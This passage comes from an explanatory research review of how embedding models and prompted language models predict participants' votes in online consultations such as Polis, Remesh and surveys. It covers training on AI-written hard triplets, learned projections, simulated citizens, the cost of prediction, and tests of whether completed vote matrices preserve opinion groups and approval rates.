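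The ratings in the three surveys can also be used to test whether similarity increases with the strength of a preference. The rank correlation between similarity and rating rose from 0.44 to 0.61 in one abortion survey, from 0.42 to 0.54 in the other, and from 0.25 to 0.39 in the chatbot survey. The correlation may have risen in the chatbot survey even though triplet accuracy fell because it pools everyone's ratings. Like a pooled AUC, it can improve even if the model gets no better at ordering each person's statements.

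### Which part of the training matters

A hard triplet is difficult in two ways, because the match uses new words and the distractor reuses old ones. Blair and colleagues tested each difficulty separately by making an easy version of each rewrite. They trained sentence-T5-XL on the four possible combinations:

| Wording of the match | Wording of the opposing statement | Real data | Hard triplets |
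|---|---|---|---|
| New | Similar to anchor | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Similar to anchor | Similar to anchor | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| New | New | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Similar to anchor | New | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | No training | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Training with opposing statements in familiar words accounts for more of the improvement than training with the other type of difficult example, but using both gives the best result, especially on real data.

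In the fourth row's triplets, the wording points to the right answer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to rely on wording less. Surprisingly, accuracy on the hard triplets still rose by 23 points, compared with 32 for the full method. Much of that gain may therefore come from showing the model examples of agreement and disagreement, whatever their wording.

On real data, the fourth row is worse than no training, but it used training settings chosen for hard triplets. In another experiment, the researchers used similar easy triplets with settings chosen to suit them. Accuracy on real data reached 67.0%, a gain about half as large as the full method's. Using triplets in which wording conflicts with views seems to add roughly another 1.5 percentage points.

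AI-written training data will contain mistakes, such as a distractor that doesn't really reverse the opinion. To see how much these matter, Blair and colleagues swapped the match and the distractor in some of the training triplets:

| Triplets swapped | Real data | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 61.2% | 17.3% |

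A few wrong labels in the training data do little harm on real data. When 50% are wrong, the labels carry no information, and the model performs about as well as it did before training. When 90% are wrong, the model learns to choose the opposing statement on most hard triplets, but it still gets 61.2% of the real triplets right. This is further evidence that a model can do fairly well on real votes while relying heavily on wording.

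GPT-4o wrote both the training and test triplets from the same instructions, so the trained model might have learned GPT-4o's habits of rewriting instead of anything about opinions. This is unlikely, because results were similar when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training triplets (80.3% accuracy on the hard triplets and 68.1% on real data) and when GPT-4o wrote them from two other sets of instructions.

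### A possible cost in topic

Training a model to distinguish opposing views may make it less sensitive to their topic. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested how well models find arguments that support or attack a claim. Before training, 39.7% of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results were on the right topic but the wrong side. That share fell to 2% after they trained it on triplets in which the wrong answer was always an argument about the same claim from the other side.

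On a separate set of arguments, however, the share of results that took the right side but on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse, and they reduced it by including off-topic arguments among the wrong answers and adding rewrites that argued the opposite side in similar words. This worked well for the Qwen model. For BGE-Large, it reduced topic errors but nearly doubled the share of results on the wrong side, to 23.2%.

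Each of Blair and colleagues' training triplets also covers a single topic, so the triplets never teach the model to reject an unrelated statement. Most of their test consultations concern a single question, so they are unlikely to reveal this problem. Bowling Green is an exception because residents could raise any local issue. Accuracy rose there too, but only slightly when each participant counts equally, so the gain is weak evidence that the method avoids topical collapse.

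### The errors that remain

Blair and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify 913 of the tuned model's mistakes. It attributed 61% to similar wording, the problem the training was meant to fix, and 17% to small differences in values between two statements that both broadly fitted the participant's views. These shares are rough, because a language model assigned the categories and the sample included at most five errors per participant.

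In a further 20.5% of cases, the participant's text contained too little information about their views. This category made up 73% of the errors in Bowling Green, where comments are short, but only 6% in the surveys that asked people to explain their opinions. If someone's only comment is about potholes, a text model has almost no information for predicting their view of school funding. Better embeddings can't supply the missing information, so Blair and colleagues suggest helping participants to write more. Many of these participants have also voted on other statements, but the tuned model doesn't use those votes.

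## How much do votes on the topic itself add?

A model can learn from votes in the same consultation which parts of a text matter for that topic. Blair and colleagues used such votes to learn a separate projection for each of their eleven datasets, and accuracy on real triplets reached 77.6%. Their general model, tuned on AI-written triplets about many topics, scored 68.6%. Some of the gain may come from the test design, because most of the statements tested also appeared in the training data, even though the participants were new.

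### One map for people and statements

The method leaves the embedding model, sentence-T5-XL, unchanged. It uses votes to learn one grid of weights, *L*, that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. STUMP applies a similar grid only to statements and learns a separate vector for each person. This method also applies *L* to the participant's own text, so a newcomer who has written something gets a position before voting.

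The score for participant *v* and statement *j* is minus the squared distance between the two converted texts, as in an ideal-point model:

*U*(*v*, *j*) = −‖*L*ᵀψ(*a*ᵥ) − *L*ᵀψ(*x*ⱼ)‖²

Here *a*ᵥ is the participant's anchor, *x*ⱼ is the statement, ψ is the embedding model, and the double bars mean length.

Suppose Ana has written that the assistant should refuse medical questions. Each embedding has two numbers, one for the position on medical caution (−1 is very cautious) and one for wording. The map keeps the caution number and drops the other:

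| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to Ana's text | Position after the map | Squared distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's text | (−0.6, 0.8) | | −0.6 | |
| It should never refuse medical questions | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| People with symptoms need a doctor, not a chatbot | (−0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | −0.96 | 0.13 |

Cosine similarity ranks the opposing statement higher because it shares Ana's words. After the map, the statement about doctors is closer.

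Training finds such weights with the Bradley-Terry loss. If both weights start at 0.5, the model places Ana's text at 0.1, the opposing statement at 0.62 and the statement about doctors at −0.62. It gives a 44% chance that she prefers the statement about doctors. If her votes show that she does, one training step of size 0.5 changes the weights to 0.61 for caution and 0.11 for wording, and the chance rises to 55%. The same weights apply to everyone, so Ana's votes also change the predictions for Ben and Dev.

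### Results by dataset

The table gives the percentage of real triplets in the right order. The last column applies a projection to embeddings from the general model.

| Dataset | Untuned model | General model | Projection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion survey 1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Abortion survey 2 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Chatbot survey | 69.7 | 65.9 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
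| Remesh, campus protests | 65.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Remesh, foreign intervention | 61.1 | 65.6 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Remesh, right to assemble | 69.9 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Polis, Seattle | 60.7 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| Polis, Bowling Green | 57.6 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| Polis, Brexit | 56.4 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| Polis, Canadian electoral reform | 55.5 | 62.5 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Polis, universal basic income | 69.2 | 61.9 | 78.4 | 72.1 |
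| Average | 65.2 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The projection beat the general model in every dataset, but half of the total gain comes from the four smallest Polis sets, which have 19 test participants combined. Without those sets, the average gain falls from 9.0 points to 7.1.

On the hard triplets, where wording points to the wrong answer, the projection scored 81.1% without having trained on such examples. The untuned model scored 48.3% with the same embeddings, so the embeddings must already contain a good deal of information about preferences. The general model scored 80.0%, but that figure appears to weight every triplet equally, while the projection's score weights every dataset equally. With equal weight per triplet, the projection would score about 79%, so the two methods perform roughly equally well on this test.

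### Does distance matter?

Blair and colleagues tested the model's assumptions by relaxing them one at a time:

| Version | Real triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, squared distance | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| A small neural network in place of the linear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Separate maps for anchors and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| One linear map, inner product (dot product) | 77.9% | 73.3% |

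The neural network did worse on both tests, probably because it was flexible enough to fit noise in the training votes. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a reward model adapted to 500 held-out users, who were apparently simulated. In one setting, a linear layer on fixed features predicted 62.9% of their preferences, versus 55.4% for a three-layer network and 52.4% for a five-layer one.

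Distance clearly helps on the hard triplets. On the real ones, the inner product leads by 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Real votes therefore don't show whether people favour statements at their own position or more extreme statements on the same side.

Blair and colleagues suggest that the length of a statement's converted embedding may reflect the statement's quality, which the inner product does not account for. Their figures cast some doubt on this. The squared distance expands into an inner product and a term for the embedding's length, and on the hard triplets that length term favoured the opposing statement on average in nine of the eleven datasets.

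A simpler explanation may be that, with a shared map and a distance score, no text can score higher for Ana than her own words. Separate maps can put the same sentence in two different places, and an inner product can give a more extreme statement a higher score than an exact copy of hers. In hard triplets, the model has to recognise a restatement of the participant's view, so this guarantee should help there. It matters less for real votes, which are on other people's statements.

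### How many dimensions, and how many votes?

A projection to a single number orders 70.1% of the real triplets correctly, slightly more than the general model. Two numbers, as on a Polis map, give 72.9%, ten give 77.1% and twenty give 77.6%. Using 50 or 100 numbers doesn't improve on twenty.

People's opinions may have more than twenty dimensions despite this plateau. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* shows that, to represent arbitrary rankings closely, a distance model may need a number of dimensions that is a substantial fraction of the number of people or statements. Bowling Green has 607 statements in the benchmark, so twenty dimensions can work well only if opinions follow strong patterns. There may be other patterns that the votes are too few or too noisy to reveal, especially patterns that concern a small group.

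The projection needs little data. When results are averaged over the datasets, the twenty-dimensional version overtakes the general model after about 50 labelled triplets per topic and stops improving at about 1,000. One person's five agree votes and ten disagree votes yield 50 triplets, but getting one triplet from each of 50 people takes 100 votes.

Earlier theory helps explain why so few votes are enough. *One for All* (2022) studies models that learn both people's ideal points and how they perceive distances between items. If the embeddings have *d* numbers and each person has a separate measure of distance, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with *d*². If everyone shares one measure, it grows with *d*, the same rate as for finding each person's ideal point alone.

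Blair and colleagues don't have to learn the ideal points, because the anchor supplies them. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) points out that when the ideal points are known, only the measure of distance is left to learn. *PAL* (2024) also scores AI outputs by distance, but has to learn the ideal points from comparisons. Using the anchor this way depends on participants writing something informative, which many in Bowling Green did not do.

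### Combining the two methods

Fitting the projection on top of the general model raised accuracy on the hard triplets from 81.1% to 87.4%, with gains in ten datasets and no change in the eleventh. On real triplets, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.0%, which is too small a difference to mean much.

Blair and colleagues think that a projection fitted to real votes keeps some wording directions because they help predict those votes. On hard triplets, those directions cause errors. The general model has already reduced the influence of wording, so fewer of these directions are left for the projection to keep. A platform with votes on a topic has little reason not to use both the general model and a fitted projection, particularly if it expects AI-written statements that express familiar views in unfamiliar words.

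### Strength of preference

The table adds the projection to the earlier comparison of cosine similarity with the surveys' ratings from 0 to 6. The figures are rank correlations:

| Survey | Ratings | Untuned model | General model | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion survey 1 | 500 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Abortion survey 2 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot survey | 1,100 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

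The projection's results in the abortion surveys are probably too favourable, because the researchers trained each map on votes from the same survey and included everyone's ratings in the correlation. They also measured cosine similarity here, although they had trained the map to use distance.

In the chatbot survey, the general model does better, even though the projection leads by almost 11 points on that survey's triplets. The benchmark includes at most 600 ratings from this survey (100 participants and six statements), so at least 500 of the 1,100 ratings in the correlation must involve other people or statements. The projection may have lost its lead because it never trained on those people or statements, or because of the switch from distance to cosine similarity.

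### New people, familiar statements

Blair and colleagues hold out participants, but not statements or topics:

| Test | People | Statements | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real triplets | New | Mostly ones that training participants had voted on | Same |
| Hard triplets | Include people from the training data | New, rewritten from participants' texts | Same |

The overlap in statements matters most in the surveys. In the first abortion survey, training and test participants rated the same five statements, so the map can be right about most newcomers just by learning which of the five are popular. This takes little data, because five statements form only ten pairs and 50 triplets cover each pair five times on average. The researchers report no baseline that predicts from popularity alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

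The Remesh datasets are a better test because each statement has only about six votes, too few to estimate its popularity with any precision. On these datasets, the projection's average gain over the general model was 5.4 points, compared with 8.8 in the surveys.

Even in the Remesh data, the map could learn that some questions attract more agreement than others. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) lists four questions about campus protests, each with about 300 participants and 300 comments. About 20 votes per person, split evenly over four questions, would allow at most 24 pairs within questions, but the benchmark has 74 triplets per participant, so it seems to pair answers to different questions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* found that agreement varies by question. Five random opinions left fewer than 5% of participants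 unrepresented on some questions and more than 20% on others.

The test participants may not be entirely new either. Other people on Remesh and Polis voted on the test participants' texts, and splitting the data by participant leaves those votes in the training data. The map may therefore place a test participant's anchor better than it would place the text of someone who has just joined.

The hard triplets come closer to testing the map on new statements, because GPT-4o wrote both options and nobody had voted on either. A map that had learned only which side is more popular would choose correctly for authors in the majority and wrongly for those in the minority. The score of 81.1% suggests that it learned more than that. But each option restates or reverses an existing opinion, while a newcomer's statement may raise a point that nobody has made.

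The hard triplets also include texts by people whose votes trained the map. The Seattle, Brexit and basic income sets together contain only 78 participant texts. The other eight datasets contribute at most 100 triplets each, so a total of 875 requires at least 75 of those 78 texts. That includes at least 10 of the 13 Seattle texts, each by a different person, which is far more than the test participants alone could have written.

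No experiment applies a map learned on one topic to another, so the 77.6% is not evidence about new topics. The general model's 68.6% is more relevant to a consultation with no votes yet. Blair and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to topic-specific preferences that only votes on the topic can reveal. Popular statements could also produce some of the gap. Hiding every vote on some statements, and comparing the map with a baseline that uses only average votes, would help separate the two explanations.

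They also propose adapting the embeddings before anyone votes, by generating hard triplets about the topic of a new consultation. A model might learn from these triplets which words signal each side of a local dispute, but it could not learn how many residents are on each side.

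## Can a language model predict votes directly?

A language model can predict a person's vote from a description of them instead of a vector that represents them. The prompt contains the description and a new statement, and the model estimates whether the person would agree. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such predictions to let small investors vote on company proposals. In the paper's notation, the predicted probability is π(*x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ), where *x*ᵢ is the information about person *i* and *p*ₖ is the proposal. With prompting alone, the function π is the same for everyone, so two people get different predictions only if their descriptions differ.

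The information about the person can include past votes, their own writing or demographic facts. For example, statement C is that the assistant should suggest likely diagnoses. To predict Chloe's vote on it, developers could write a prompt that lists her three earlier votes, then gives C and leaves the vote blank. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "agree" gets 0.45 and "disagree" gets 0.30, the predicted chance that she agrees is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. Developers can also fine-tune the model on real votes, which changes π itself.

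### The 2023 Polis pilot

The organisation behind Polis worked with Anthropic to test whether a language model could predict votes. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) used votes from Bowling Green and a 170-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning. The prompt for each vote included at most the 30 votes that the participant had cast just before it, and none of their later votes.

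The predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, which means when the model gave a 70% chance of agreement, people agreed about 70% of the time. In most cases the model was at least 90% confident, and its accuracy in those cases roughly matched its confidence.

Small and colleagues don't give an accuracy figure or the number of test votes, though their description implies a minimum accuracy. If half the predictions are right 90% of the time and the rest are no better than a coin toss, accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. But most Polis votes are agree votes, so a model that always predicted "agree" might have done as well.

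A well-calibrated model can also be wrong about groups. Suppose everyone in one group agrees with a statement, and 60% of another group of the same size do. A model that predicts 80% for every person is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about both groups. Small and colleagues similarly warned that the predictions might misrepresent people whose views don't fit the usual ideological patterns.

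### Prompting against a trained embedding model

Kim and Lee compared their embedding model with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 2018 General Social Survey. They tried prompts with demographics alone, with ten random answers added, and with answers to the ten questions most closely correlated with the target question. The last kind worked best:

| What is missing | Embedding model | GPT-4o, best prompt |
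|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 78.7% correct | 70.3% correct |
| All answers to a question | 67.2% correct | 70.3% correct |

GPT-4o has the same score in both rows because it wasn't trained on the survey data, so removing a question from that data didn't affect it. Kim and Lee call the two methods roughly comparable on new questions because a second measure slightly favoured their own model.

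Neither row is a fair comparison. The embedding model learned about each respondent from all their remaining answers, while GPT-4o saw only ten. But nobody can know which ten questions correlate best with a new one until some people have answered it, so 70.3% is probably too high for a statement without votes. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

### Augmented democracy in Brazil

Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could help citizens take part in more decisions by representing their preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026; results first appeared in 2024) tests this idea with data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro.

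One study fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on the other half. The prompts described each person by demographics and political orientation, and the training data included each pair of proposals in both orders. LLaMA-2 7B predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 7B 69.4% and Falcon 7B 69.3%. Without fine-tuning, the models always picked the proposal listed first.

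The main baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models and four combinations of voter and programme. When left-wing participants chose between a Lula proposal and one that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every language model at least 80%. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction.

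Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models capture preferences that go beyond party lines, but they may only have learned which proposals are popular. The study split the data by participant, so the training half contained about 4,360 choices, enough for each proposal to appear about 130 times. A baseline that always picked the more popular proposal would have shown how much describing the participant improved the predictions.

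The predictions were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. The gaps remained after he retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. Order still mattered after fine-tuning, and in some cases a model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

The method was more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño-Rosero took a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, and calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings it won. These rates explained about 30% of the variation in the win rates for all 267 people. Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people raised that to about 75%. The benefit shrank as the sample grew, and he recommends the method only for samples below about 30% of participants.

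### Newer models and simulated citizens

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, include the popularity baseline. They gave profiles of 1,991 Chilean adults to open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families and asked which of two policies each person would choose. On two held-out choices per person, the results were:

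| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Prompted language models | 53.0–61.4% |
| Two-dimensional embedding model | 66.2% |
| Popularity of each proposal | 67.9% |
| Demographics and proposal | 68.7% |

Every prompted model did worse than a method that ignores the person and uses only popularity. The embedding model also did worse, although it had learned from the participants' other choices. Two dimensions and about 18 choices per person were apparently not enough to improve on popularity.

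*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, excludes majority-answer baselines because they require human answers to the target questions. That makes sense for a question nobody has answered, but a platform filling in missing votes already has votes on most of its statements and can compute the baseline from them.

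Small changes to the prompt had large effects in the Chilean study and in its French and Brazilian replications. Swapping the order of the two policies changed 12% to 31% of choices. One prompt gave each person's position on a left-right scale as a number without labelling the ends of the scale, and Qwen3-32B seems to have read the scale backwards for Chile. The left-right differences over proposals among simulated people had a correlation of −0.44 with those among real people. Labelling the ends raised the correlation to 0.41, but raised agreement with real people's choices by only about four percentage points.

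*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The study built 640 simulated Koreans and compared their answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. GPT-6-sol's answers differed from those of the matching demographic group by 29 points on average. When the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons.

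A full life story didn't improve on four demographic facts. Averaged over the whole sample, the gap from the surveys was 41 points with no description of the person, 30 points with the four facts and 31 points with the life story. The simulations also stereotyped people, giving one typical answer for a varied group. Under the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people.

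Jang and colleagues also simulated 498 real respondents to a 2017 Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the real respondents who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. Across the six models, the simulated share ranged from 29% to 89%.

### Do past votes fix the problem?

The Korean and Chilean tests used profiles, while a consultation platform has people's votes. The evidence is mixed on how much a personal history improves predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment that scored a model by dividing its accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The model scored 0.83 when given an interview with the person and 0.74 when given only demographics. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites another study in which long survey histories did no better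 than demographics.

How a person's history is presented to the model may matter as much as its length. The Polis pilot could fit only 30 votes in a prompt, and current models accept far more. Yet in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of held-out answers exactly when given a full survey transcript and 62.3% when given a learned representation that picked out the relevant answers.

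People with no past votes are still hard to predict. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that predictions of finance chiefs' survey responses were best when the model had their past answers and poor for first-time respondents. Unlike an embedding model without text or demographics, a prompted model can always produce a prediction for someone with no votes, but that prediction may be little more than a guess about a typical person.

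In the test closest to the pilot, Lequeu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with participants' agree and disagree votes in three consultations. No method they compared, including prompting, was clearly best on all their measures. Nobody appears to have published a test of a leading 2026 model on held-out Polis or Remesh votes, so it is unclear how well one would predict them.

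### What 238 million predictions cost

The Future of Europe consultation, which Lequeu and colleagues call Eurhope, has 54,421 participants and 4,366 statements, or about 238 million participant-statement pairs. They judged that prompting a language model would not scale to this size, and used it only on three smaller consultations with about 740,000 pairs in total.

For Eurhope, an embedding model needs one vector per participant and one per statement, 58,787 in total. If each vector has 50 numbers, predicting every participant's vote on every statement takes 238 million × 50, or about 12 billion, multiplications. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so all these predictions take about as much arithmetic as processing a token and a half. Training the vectors and embedding the statements add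 to this, but the total stays small.

For the language model, suppose each statement takes 30 tokens. The average participant cast 16 votes, so a prompt with those votes and one new statement has about 500 tokens. Predicting the full matrix would take about 120 billion tokens, which would cost $12,000 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million. If the software processed each person's history once and reused the result, each prediction would need only the 30 tokens of the new statement, and the cost would fall to roughly $700. At $5 per million tokens, the two costs would be about $600,000 and $36,000.

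Prompting a small model for Eurhope is thus affordable for a well-funded consultation, though slow and wasteful. The larger problem is that each new statement requires another 54,421 predictions, one per participant, whereas an embedding model needs only one more vector. An organiser who only wants a statement's approval rate could save 98% of the cost by predicting votes for 1,000 random participants, but this would still be expensive for a developer who wants to score every answer a chatbot writes.

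### Checking and explaining the predictions

Embedding models and prompted models both need their probabilities checked against real votes. Kim and Lee found that averaging their embedding model's probabilities could misstate the share of people who agree, especially near 0% or 100%, so they fitted a correction. A platform could correct a prompted model's probabilities in the same way if it has votes to compare them with.

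Kim and Lee's model also underestimated how much people within a demographic group differ, so stereotyping is not unique to prompting either. However, prompted models seem to understate variation more severely. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the human variance.

Prompted models can also err consistently in one direction. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared the voting advice a language model gave Germans with that of a distance model, which picks the party closest to each voter on the issues. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. But the language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the distance model recommended it to 20% and 15% reported having voted for it.

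A prompt is easier to read than a person vector, and a participant could correct a false statement in it, but reading the prompt doesn't explain the prediction. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that researchers lack a good account of why a language model picks one proposal over another, and the effects of word order suggest that some of the reasons have nothing to do with the person. The axes of an embedding have no names, but the dot product shows how much each axis contributed and doesn't depend on the order of the statements. The learned representation in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* partly addresses the difficulty of explaining prompted predictions, because it records which past answers affect a prediction and in which direction.

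### Combining the two

A language model could predict a small number of votes, and a cheaper factorization model could then learn from both the real and predicted votes to fill in the rest. Predicting 200 votes on each Eurhope statement would mean about 870,000 predictions, which is 0.4% of the full matrix and close to the number of real votes.

The nearest tested example is *VoteGCL* (2025), a recommender system method that has a language model rank items for a user several times, combines the rankings by majority vote, and adds the result to the training data of a graph model. More rankings improved accuracy but required more computation. The method has not been shown to work on political opinions, where the graph model could learn the language model's stereotypes as if they were real votes. Giving predicted votes less weight than real ones in training, and testing only on real ones, would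 limit this problem.

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) combine the methods to model a population. They prompt a language model to play many varied characters, then use regression to weight the characters so that their combined answers match a real survey. If one character says yes to a question and another says no, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce a population in which 70% say yes. The same weights then predict answers to other questions in the survey.

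Across 14 US surveys, the method cost about $0.80 per survey. Its average squared error on held-out questions was 0.014, which means a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the share of respondents choosing an answer. The characters do not correspond to real people, so the method cannot fill in anyone's missing vote.

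## Do accurate predictions preserve groups and levels of support?

People who read the results of a consultation usually want to know which statements had wide support and which groups disagreed. A model can predict individual votes fairly well and still get both wrong. Lequeu and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. Group A supports one statement and opposes another, and group B does the opposite, so each statement has 50% support overall. A model that predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups gets the overall figures right but misses the disagreement. Comparing the model's accuracy across the two groups would not reveal this, because the model is equally inaccurate for both.

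A model can predict most votes correctly and still miss the opinion groups. Suppose everyone agrees with 90 of 100 statements, and the groups take opposite sides on the other ten. A model that predicts agreement on the 90 and tosses a coin for each vote on the other ten is right 95% of the time, and its balanced accuracy is about 74%, but its predictions contain no opinion groups. Low overall accuracy would reveal this failure if every statement divided the groups.

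### How errors add up

The obvious way to estimate a statement's approval rate is to predict every missing vote and count the agree votes. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) calls this "classify and count" and shows that it is rarely unbiased. Let *α* be the real share of agree votes, and suppose the model correctly identifies a share *p*⁺ of agree votes and a share *p*⁻ of disagree votes. The predicted share of agree votes is then, on average:

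*p*⁺*α* + (1 − *p*⁻)(1 − *α*)

The second term counts the disagree votes that the model mistakes for agree votes. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are both 75%, balanced accuracy is also 75%, and the predicted rates are:

| Real approval rate | Predicted approval rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 35% |

Every rate moves towards 50%, so the population looks more divided than it is. The prediction is unbiased only when the real rate equals (1 − *p*⁻) / (2 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻), which is 50% here.

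Prediction errors can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose 70% of people agree with a statement, and nothing in the data shows which ones. The most accurate prediction for each person is "agree", which is right 70% of the time. But if a platform fills in missing votes with these predictions, all of the filled-in votes will be "agree". Averaging the model's probabilities, which would be 70% for everyone, avoids this problem.

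An organiser who knows the error rates can correct the bias. In the table, subtracting 25 points from the predicted rate and dividing by 0.5 turns 65% back into 80%. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) presents a method from quantification learning, the field that develops such corrections. The method improves most on existing ones when checked cases far outnumber unchecked ones, but the Future of Europe consultation has more than 250 blanks for every vote. Error rates also differ between statements, and ten votes on a statement are too few to measure them. Even a perfect correction fixes only the total and doesn't show who disagrees.

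### Do people with similar texts vote alike?

Some methods look for groups in what people write. Blair and colleagues tested whether people whose texts place them in the same cluster also approve each other's comments. For each participant in three Remesh consultations, they averaged the embeddings of everything the participant wrote. They used k-means to divide the participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters, then compared each person's votes on comments from their own cluster with their votes on comments from other clusters.

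Suppose Ana agreed with 8 of the 10 comments she voted on from her own cluster and 14 of the 20 from other clusters. Her approval rates are 80% and 70%, a difference of 10 points. Blair and colleagues average these rates over the people in each cluster, giving more weight to those who cast more votes, and then over the clusters. They call the difference between the two averages the lift. When they shuffled the cluster labels, the lift stayed within half a point of zero, so a lift of several points means the clusters reflect real differences in voting.

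The table shows the lift in percentage points, averaged over the four numbers of clusters:

| Consultation | Untuned model | General model | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 8.4 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Right to assemble | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The lift is smallest for the right to assemble, where participants approved about 78% of the comments from their own cluster and there was little disagreement for the clusters to capture.

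The general model's lift was 1.1 points higher than the untuned model's, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.8. The projection's lift was 1.0 points higher, but its interval runs from −1.3 to 3.1, so the projection may be no better than the untuned model. The paper's main text calls both gains significant, but its figures support this only for the general model.

The projection's interval is wide mainly because of the foreign intervention consultation. The projection's lift there was 10.1 points with three clusters and 11.4 with five, but only 0.7 with eight and 2.6 with ten. The untuned model's lift was 7.7 with eight clusters and 6.0 with ten, so the data contained that many useful divisions. An organiser who used the projection would need to try several numbers of clusters before trusting the groups.

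The projection also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to votes from the same consultations. Even the general model's interval is probably too narrow, since the twelve combinations of consultation and cluster count reuse the same three sets of people. Tuning therefore probably produces a small gain, but the evidence comes from a single platform.

### Measuring what a completed matrix preserves

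Blair and colleagues' clustering test uses only recorded votes, so it can't show whether a model preserves groups when it predicts the missing votes. Lequeu and colleagues designed three measures of how a whole vote matrix changes when a model completes it. These measures allow only agree or disagree in each cell, so they count rounded predictions, not probabilities.

**Approval rate hit ratio** is the share of statements whose approval rate in the completed matrix is statistically plausible given the recorded votes. To decide what is plausible, they calculate a 95% Wilson interval for each statement. If a share *p* of *n* recorded votes are agree votes, the interval is:

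(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 40 agree votes out of 50, the interval is (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67% to 89%. If the completed matrix gives the statement an approval rate of 75%, it counts as a hit because it falls inside this interval, while 62% would be a miss.

The same measure is much stricter for statements with many votes:

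| Agree votes | All votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 40 | 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 400 | 500 | 76% to 83% |

A completed rate of 62% would count as a hit for the statement with five votes, but even 75% would count as a miss for the statement with 500 votes.

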